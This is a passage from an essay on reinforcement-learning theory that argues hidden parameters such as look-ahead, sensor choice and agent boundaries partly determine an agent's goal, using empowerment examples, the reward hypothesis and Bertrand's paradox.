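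Defenders of universal priors usually reply that predictions from different machines converge as evidence accumulates. In 2023 the philosopher Sven Neth pointed out that this reply conflicts with their answer to another objection, that no program can compute a universal prior exactly. They answer that objection by appealing to computable approximations, but these don't always converge. The choice of machine may therefore still affect the predictions of an agent that someone could build.

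### Guarantees on every machine

Another approach is to accept any universal prior and use exploration to correct its mistakes. Leike and Hutter attribute AIXI's problem to discounting, which makes it start collecting rewards before it has explored enough, so it keeps its prior's biases. BayesExp counteracts this by adding periods of exploration. In any computable world, and with any universal prior, the average gap between the best achievable value and BayesExp's value shrinks to zero.

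An average can hide occasional lapses. An agent that did as badly as possible at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would have lapsed 11 times by step 1,024, or in about 1% of its steps. A stronger guarantee requires the gap itself to shrink to zero. No deterministic agent can meet this standard in every computable world, but an agent that sometimes acts at random can. In 2019, Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter described such an agent, Inq, which is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more.

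These agents can escape a dogma, but only by testing it. Leike and Hutter warn that BayesExp must take exploratory actions even when it knows they are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. In Aslanides's maze, an agent with enough additional exploration would eventually step onto the tile it believed to be a trap. It would benefit because the maze had no traps, but the same step would ruin it if the belief were correct. The guarantee would hold in either case because, like the one for Thompson sampling, it doesn't count the loss from walking into a trap.

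*A Model-Free Universal AI* introduces AIQI, an agent with a slightly weaker form of the strong guarantee. For each available action, AIQI predicts the total discounted reward over a fixed number of steps, without modeling the world. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a constant probability τ it picks an action at random. For any positive tolerance ε, some choice of settings eventually keeps the gap between AIQI's value and the best achievable value within ε.

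The guarantee requires a "grain of truth", which means that AIQI's hypotheses must include the true probabilities of its own future rewards. Those probabilities depend on how AIQI will act, and its actions depend on its hypotheses. One way to resolve this circularity is to use a reflective oracle, an idealised device that can answer questions about programs that consult the same device. It must also be possible to estimate the world's behaviour with the oracle's help. Under these assumptions, AIQI reaches the required standard whatever positive weight the prior gives the true hypothesis, though the choice of prior may affect how long this takes.

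AIQI's constant random exploration can be dangerous. With two buttons and τ = 1%, AIQI presses the button it considers worse on 0.5% of its steps. If that button is fatal, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. A smaller τ delays the accident, but an agent that always has a fatal button available will almost certainly press it eventually.

These guarantees concern rewards that the environment supplies, so they don't apply directly to an agent rewarded for information gain. Like the guarantee for knowledge seekers, they don't determine which of two rooms an agent should enter when the doors lock permanently.

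## Are the remaining choices normative?

A finished robot comes with a particular set of sensors, a shortest reaction time and a failure rate, and these settle some of the parameters. For a robot that somebody has yet to design, no method has settled them all. According to the relocation claim, the leftover choices are partly choices of goal. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Changing the hidden parameters changes which states or policies the agent prefers.
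2. Neither the environment nor the reward's formula fixes the parameters.
3. Whoever fixes something that determines the agent's preferences settles part of what it pursues.

If all three are true, whoever sets the parameters decides part of what the agent pursues, even without writing down a goal.

### Testing the premises

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) offers a way to make the first premise precise. It compares a reward function to a sentence, with the numbers as its form and the order in which it ranks policies as its meaning. Two reward functions that rank all policies in the same order express the same goal. Switching from bits to natural units therefore changes only the form of an empowerment reward, but changing the look-ahead from one press to four changes its meaning, because the two doors swap places in the ranking.

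Small details can also change the meaning of a reward. Abel and Ho describe a runner who rewards herself whenever she improves on the previous day's time. If she isn't penalised for getting slower, she can collect rewards forever by alternately slowing down and speeding up. Similarly, an agent rewarded for every rise in its empowerment but not penalised for a fall would walk back and forth between a corner and the centre of a maze.

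The second premise is a claim about the arguments people have tried so far. The search for a natural reference machine failed, for example, but a new argument could still succeed.

The third premise needs a restriction. Someone who locks a door also affects what a robot does, but the robot may still prefer the room it can no longer enter. To tell a change of goal from a change of circumstances, we can keep the agent's options and information the same and see whether its ranking changes. By this test, the look-ahead is part of the goal. When it is reduced from four presses to one, the agent comes to prefer the ring room, even though the rooms, the buttons and its knowledge are the same. The reference machine is a borderline case because its effect depends on the agent. If the reward is external, changing the machine changes only the agent's beliefs, but a knowledge seeker's reward is calculated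 from its beliefs, so the reward changes too.

### Bodies, beliefs and boundaries

A defender of these rewards can reply that sensors, motors and priors describe what an agent is and what it believes, not what it wants. For example, a blind person and a sighted person can take different routes to the same destination, and a designer who leaves out a camera to save money hasn't changed the robot's goal.

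This is true of a robot that delivers parcels. Without a camera it may take a worse route, but the parcel's arrival counts just as much. Empowerment has no such target independent of the sensor. In the basic two-room example, the agent knows the whole floor plan. If its sensor shows only which half of the branching room it is in, the agent still knows that there are 16 end cells and how to reach each one. It enters the ring room because the sensor has changed its standard of success, so that the differences between those cells no longer count towards its reward.

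The reply is stronger for animals and existing robots, which come with their own senses. But someone still has to say where the agent ends and its environment begins. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a system is an agent at all depends on a "reference frame" made up of a boundary, a set of causal variables for deciding whether the system is the source of its actions, a principle for deciding whether it is meaningfully pursuing a goal, and a rule for which changes in behaviour count as adapting. They recall Niels Bohr's example of a stick, which can count as part of the person holding it or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. They also cite Nan Jiang, who showed that a learning program's best policy can depend on where we draw its boundary.

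Where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn can determine which of the two doors a robot chooses. With a look-ahead of four, the robot chooses the ring room if the record of its button presses counts as a sensor reading, and the branching room otherwise. If the record is on a memory chip, the chip is part of the agent when the boundary runs around the casing, but part of the environment when it runs around the processor, so that reading the chip is a kind of sensing.

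Abel and colleagues argue only informally that the choice of frame is arbitrary, and they leave a precise definition and a proof to later work. They also leave open how to choose a frame, but they mention the possibility of picking the one that best predicts or explains the system, an idea based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work. This criterion doesn't depend on anyone's wishes, so it could be canonical for a system that is already running. The designer of the robot with the chip can't use it, because there is no behaviour to predict until the designer has programmed one boundary or the other.

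Dependence on a frame is sometimes harmless. In physics, speed depends on the observer, but observers can convert each other's measurements and agree on whether two balls collide. Two robots with different boundaries can also convert each other's scores, but they will still go through different doors.

### How far can sensors alone steer an agent?

Another reply is that hidden parameters offer far fewer possibilities than a hand-written reward. We can measure the difference in the two rooms.

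Suppose a designer can choose only which cells the sensor distinguishes, while the empowerment formula, the rooms, the buttons and the look-ahead of four presses are fixed. The agent always moves to where its empowerment will be highest. The designer wants it to finish in end cell 11 of the branching room, and gives it a sensor with a single lamp that lights only in that cell.

- In the ring room the lamp can never light, so the room scores 0 bits. From the entrance of the branching room the agent can finish with the lamp on or off, which scores 1 bit. It enters the branching room.
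- At each of the first three forks, one button keeps cell 11 within reach and leads to a cell worth 1 bit. The other leads to a cell worth 0 bits. The agent takes the right turning every time.
- At the fourth fork, one button leads to cell 11 and the other to the cell next to it. Both are dead ends worth 0 bits, so the agent has no preference.

The designer can therefore bring the agent within one press of any end cell, but can't make the last choice for it, because the agent gains nothing from having the lamp on. The designer can also send the agent to the ring room, using a sensor that shows the exact cell there and nothing in the branching room. No sensor can make the agent prefer one ring cell to another, because the agent can reach the same four cells from each.

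| What the designer chooses | Most specific results available | Bits of choice |
|---|---|---|
| The look-ahead, with an exact sensor | Either room | 1 |
| The sensor, with a look-ahead of four | The ring room, or any of 8 pairs of end cells | log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 |
| A hand-written reward | Any of 4 ring cells or 16 end cells | log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 |

The reply is right about the look-ahead, which leaves little room for choice. But the sensor alone gives the designer almost three quarters as much choice, in bits, as a hand-written reward. Salge and colleagues suggest using a location sensor for an agent that should concentrate on moving, which is a mild version of shaping behaviour through the choice of sensor.

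A simple rule limits this kind of steering in any predictable world. For two states X and Y and a look-ahead of *n*, some sensor ranks Y above X exactly when an agent starting from Y can finish in at least two different states, at least one of which it could not reach from X.

One such sensor shows only whether the agent is in Z. With it, Y scores 1 bit and X scores 0. Conversely, if every state within reach from Y is also within reach from X, then Y can't score higher than X with any sensor, because however we group the states, every reading the agent can get from Y is also available from X. If only one state is within reach from Y, Y scores 0 bits with every sensor.

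*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a hand-written reward can make any fixed rule for choosing actions optimal, by giving +1 when the agent follows the rule and −1 when it doesn't. In the 10 by 10 maze with a look-ahead of 100 steps, by contrast, a designer can't steer the agent by choosing its sensors, because all cells score equally whichever sensors are chosen.

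### The settings that a goal would supply

An ordinary reward also needs a description of states, a set of actions and a discount, and someone has to write the reward itself. A defender of environment-derived rewards can therefore say that they remove the largest of these choices, even if they leave the others.

However, a goal helps to determine the other items, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows. The paper starts from someone's preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. These preferences "make no reference to the environment", which only limits the histories that can occur. The paper proves that a reward based on the latest observation and action, summed with a discount that may vary from step to step, can represent the preferences if and only if five conditions hold. Four are von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard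 axioms for consistent choice between gambles. Under the fifth, putting the same step before two histories shrinks the difference in value between them by a factor γ that depends only on that step.

This makes the discount something we can find out by asking. Suppose Alice is waiting for a parcel and we offer her two gambles.

| | Probability 5/9 | Probability 4/9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | She waits an hour and gets the parcel | She learns at once that there is no parcel |
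| Gamble 2 | She waits an hour and gets no parcel | She gets the parcel at once |

Let the parcel be worth 1, no parcel 0 and the hour of waiting −*c*. If Alice has no preference between the gambles, then

(5/9)(γ − c) = (5/9)(−c) + 4/9

The cost of waiting cancels out, and γ is 4/5 for an hour's delay. Alice's goal also determines which states to merge. If she doesn't care about the colour of the box, states that differ only in that colour can be merged. An agent without an external goal has no one like Alice whose answers could fix these settings. The reply is correct that removing the goal removes something, but the goal also made the remaining settings technical.

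The comparison doesn't always favour external rewards. Suppose a robot can take either of two actions in each of two states. Alice approves if it takes different actions in the two states and disapproves if it takes the same action in both. A reward based only on the latest state and action can make both approved policies optimal only if the two actions are equally good in each state, but then the policies she disapproves of are optimal too. Bowling and colleagues explain that her preference breaks their fifth condition. The first axiom also requires that she can compare any two outcomes, and some people deny that virtues such as justice and mercy are comparable. If Alice can't compare them, an external reward would impose a ranking she doesn't have.

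Empowerment can't be expressed as a preference over histories. A robot could stand still and see the same wall forever in each of two rooms, where its buttons work in the first room but their wires are cut in the second. The histories are identical, so no such preference can distinguish them, yet the robot may have two bits of empowerment in the first room and has none in the second. If the robot estimates its empowerment from its history so far, identical histories give identical scores, but the estimate then depends on a prior.

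### Preferences that survive every setting

Some preferences may hold for every reasonable setting of the parameters, so the parameters can't be responsible for them. The rule about sensors provides examples. With a look-ahead of four, no grouping of cells ranks a later cell of the branching room above the entrance, or a dead end above anything else. Someone who fears that the designer has rigged the sensor can rely on these rankings.

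But they don't determine which door the agent should choose. The entrance of the branching room and a cell of the ring room each lead somewhere the other doesn't, so either can score higher, depending on the sensor. The agent can also end up in a dead end despite the agreement that dead ends score lowest. With an exact sensor and a look-ahead of four, it enters the branching room, where every route ends in one.

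The word "reasonable" also leaves a choice open. With an exact sensor, every look-ahead from three to ten presses favours the branching room. If the range starts at one press, the look-aheads no longer all agree. Whoever chooses the range needs to justify it without assuming which door is preferred.

A preference that holds at every parameter setting must come from the formula itself. All versions of empowerment rank dead ends low because empowerment measures an agent's options, but an agent that seeks entropy may choose a dead end that has a television showing random images. Even if all settings of one formula agree, we therefore still have to choose between formulas. Someone who wants to settle down for good could reasonably reject empowerment at every setting.

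### Averages and lists

Instead of choosing one setting, a designer could average the scores from several. Suppose one sensor shows the exact cell, and another shows the exact cell in the ring room but only the half in the branching room. The ring room scores 2 bits with both. The branching room scores 4 bits with the first and 1 bit with the second. If the exact sensor has weight *w*, the branching room's average is

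4w + (1 − w) = 1 + 3w

The branching room's weighted average is more than 2 bits when *w* is above one third. Equal weights look fair and give 2.5 bits, so the agent enters the branching room. But the designer might also list two more sensors, one showing whether the last turning was left or right and the other showing which of two colours the end cell has. Each gives the branching room 1 bit and leaves the ring room at 2. With equal weights for all four sensors, the branching room averages 1.75 bits, so the agent enters the ring room.

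Averaging the two ways of weighting doesn't help. The exact sensor had a weight of 1/2 in the short list and 1/4 in the long one, which average to 3/8, but the designer could have picked that number at the start. Adding more layers of averaging still produces a single set of weights that the designer could have picked directly.

Philosophers know this problem from the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. *HPS 0628 Paradox*, a set of course notes from the University of Pittsburgh, applies the principle to an object of unknown colour. The object is either red or not red, so red has a probability of 1/2. The same reasoning gives black and blue 1/2 each, so the three probabilities add up to more than 1. According to the notes, using the finest possible division does not solve the problem, though it seems to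 at first.

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a harder version in 1889. Someone draws an equilateral triangle inside a circle, then a random chord (a straight line between two points on the circle). How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

| What is equally likely | When the chord is longer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Each position of one end, with the other at a corner of the triangle | The free end lies on the opposite third of the circle | 1/3 |
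| Each distance from the centre, up to the radius | The distance is less than half the radius | 1/2 |
| Each position of the chord's midpoint inside the circle | The midpoint lies in a central disc with a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

Each row treats its possibilities equally. Shackel argues in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* that there are exactly two strategies for resolving the paradox. One is to say that the question conflates several problems, and the other is to show that it has a single answer. Hidden parameters allow the same two strategies. If each look-ahead defines a different reward, someone must choose among the rewards, as the relocation claim says, but if there is only one proper reward, someone must find the canonical look-ahead.

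Jaynes looked for a single answer in the problem's symmetries, as he did for reference densities. As *what makes a probability question well defined part ii* explains, he noticed that the problem doesn't specify the circle's size or position, so the answer shouldn't depend on them. This requirement gives 1/2. The same reasoning can show that the left and right halves of the branching room should get the same score, since swapping them changes nothing. But it can't compare the branching room with the ring room, because no symmetry turns one into the other.

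Bertrand's paradox is still disputed. Shackel and Rowbottom (2019) argue in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle* that choosing the probabilities with the highest entropy works no better than the principle of indifference and creates a new paradox. Shackel's book (2024) presents Bertrand's paradox as a general threat to probabilities over continuous sets of states.

Nelson Goodman found a related problem with the words we use to describe evidence. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain date or blue afterwards, and "bleen" if it is blue before the date or green afterwards. Suppose the date falls halfway through an agent's life, and the agent is rewarded for dividing its lifetime evenly among the possible sensor readings. With an ordinary colour sensor, the agent gets 0 bits from a lamp that is always green and 1 bit from a lamp that turns from green to blue on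 the date. A grue–bleen sensor reverses the two scores, because it reads the constant lamp as "grue" and then "bleen", and the changing lamp as "grue" throughout.

The grue sensor seems like a cheat because it needs a clock. Goodman answered that someone who starts with "grue" and "bleen" has to mention a date to define "green". An engineer can still insist that a green detector works without a clock, which is a fact about hardware and doesn't depend on anyone's goals. Requiring sensors to work without a clock would rule out the grue sensor, but not the lamp that lights only in cell 11, which doesn't need one either.

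Counting outcomes can test a choice of probabilities, but not a choice of rewards. If people throw thousands of straws onto a circle, they can count the long chords and see which answer fits their way of throwing. No such count could show that the ring room deserves a higher score than the branching room.

### Settings chosen in advance and settings chosen for their results

Designers often adjust rewards until they like the result. *The reward problem* (2024) quotes Kenji Doya's remark from 2007 that the process "takes a lot of trial and error", and Jung and colleagues found their look-aheads by trial and error too. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, describe such a search in terms of an agent, a set of environments, a set of candidate rewards and a fitness function that scores the agent's whole history. The best reward is the one that leads to the highest expected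 fitness, and it need not resemble the fitness function.

In one of their experiments, a simulated animal lived for 75,000 steps on a 6 by 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step on which it wasn't hungry. Drinking didn't add to its fitness, but the animal couldn't eat while it was thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 rewards that depended only on hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. Every reward that beat the best purely food-based one penalised thirst in this way. If the penalty was too large, the animal drank so often that it ate too little.

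The animal that played with boxes came from the same kind of search. In one version, the boxes contained no food during the first half of the animal's life. The best reward function still rewarded it for opening them, so it already knew how to get food when food appeared.

Other researchers also give an agent one reward and judge it by a different measure. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues consider a designer who does this with two rewards, which can help when the agent's computing power is limited. In *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019) compared 14 rewards computed from an agent's own learning. They judged them by the average error of all the agent's predictions, and the agent never sees this average.

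A designer who tries several look-aheads and keeps the one that makes a pendulum balance is doing a small search of this kind, with balancing as the fitness function. The number of candidates limits how much information about the designer's wishes the search can convey. A choice among four look-aheads can convey at most 2 bits, and a choice among 3,240 rewards at most about 11.7 bits (log₂ 3,240).

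A parameter set in advance is different if the designer didn't consider where the agent would go. A designer who picks a look-ahead of four only because the computer can't handle five has not built in a preference for the branching room. But choosing the number before running the program doesn't guarantee that the designer had no such preference, because anyone who understands the two rooms can predict the result without running it.

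Even a choice made with no goal in mind leaves the result arbitrary. If the designer tosses a coin to choose between a look-ahead of one and a look-ahead of four, the agent's preference between the doors depends on the coin. That preference comes from neither anyone's wishes nor the environment. The relocation claim should therefore distinguish tuning a parameter, which puts the designer's goal into the reward, from fixing it blindly, which gives the agent a goal that nobody has chosen.

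### Would a unique reward be worth pursuing?

Suppose someone proved that only one formula, with one value for every parameter, satisfied a set of attractive conditions. We would then know how to measure something, but not what to do with the measurement. If the formula were empowerment with an exact sensor and a look-ahead of four, three agents could use it and still behave differently. An agent that maximises empowerment enters the branching room, and one that minimises it enters the ring room. An agent that keeps empowerment as close to three bits as it can, as an animal regulates its body temperature, has no preference between the two rooms.

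The most promising reason to maximise empowerment is that options are useful for almost any goal. Salge and colleagues ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew, and expect most people to say yes even when they have no bottle to open. They treat empowerment as a stand-in for being prepared, and being prepared as a stand-in for an organism's future reproductive success. This is a good reason for an agent that has other goals, or may acquire some, to keep its options open. It also makes empowerment an instrument in Singh, Lewis and Barto's sense. Maximising empowerment works against a goal that is in a place with few options because, as Salge and colleagues say, the agent won't seek out such a place.

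Abel and Ho leave open whether a theory of goals should begin with rewards or preferences. Bowling and colleagues begin with preferences. The resulting reward is unique apart from its scale, and the person who holds the preferences has a reason to want an agent to pursue it, because it expresses what they already want. If a theory begins with a reward instead, a uniqueness proof shows that no other formula meets the conditions, but someone could accept the proof and still prefer the ring room without making a mathematical mistake.
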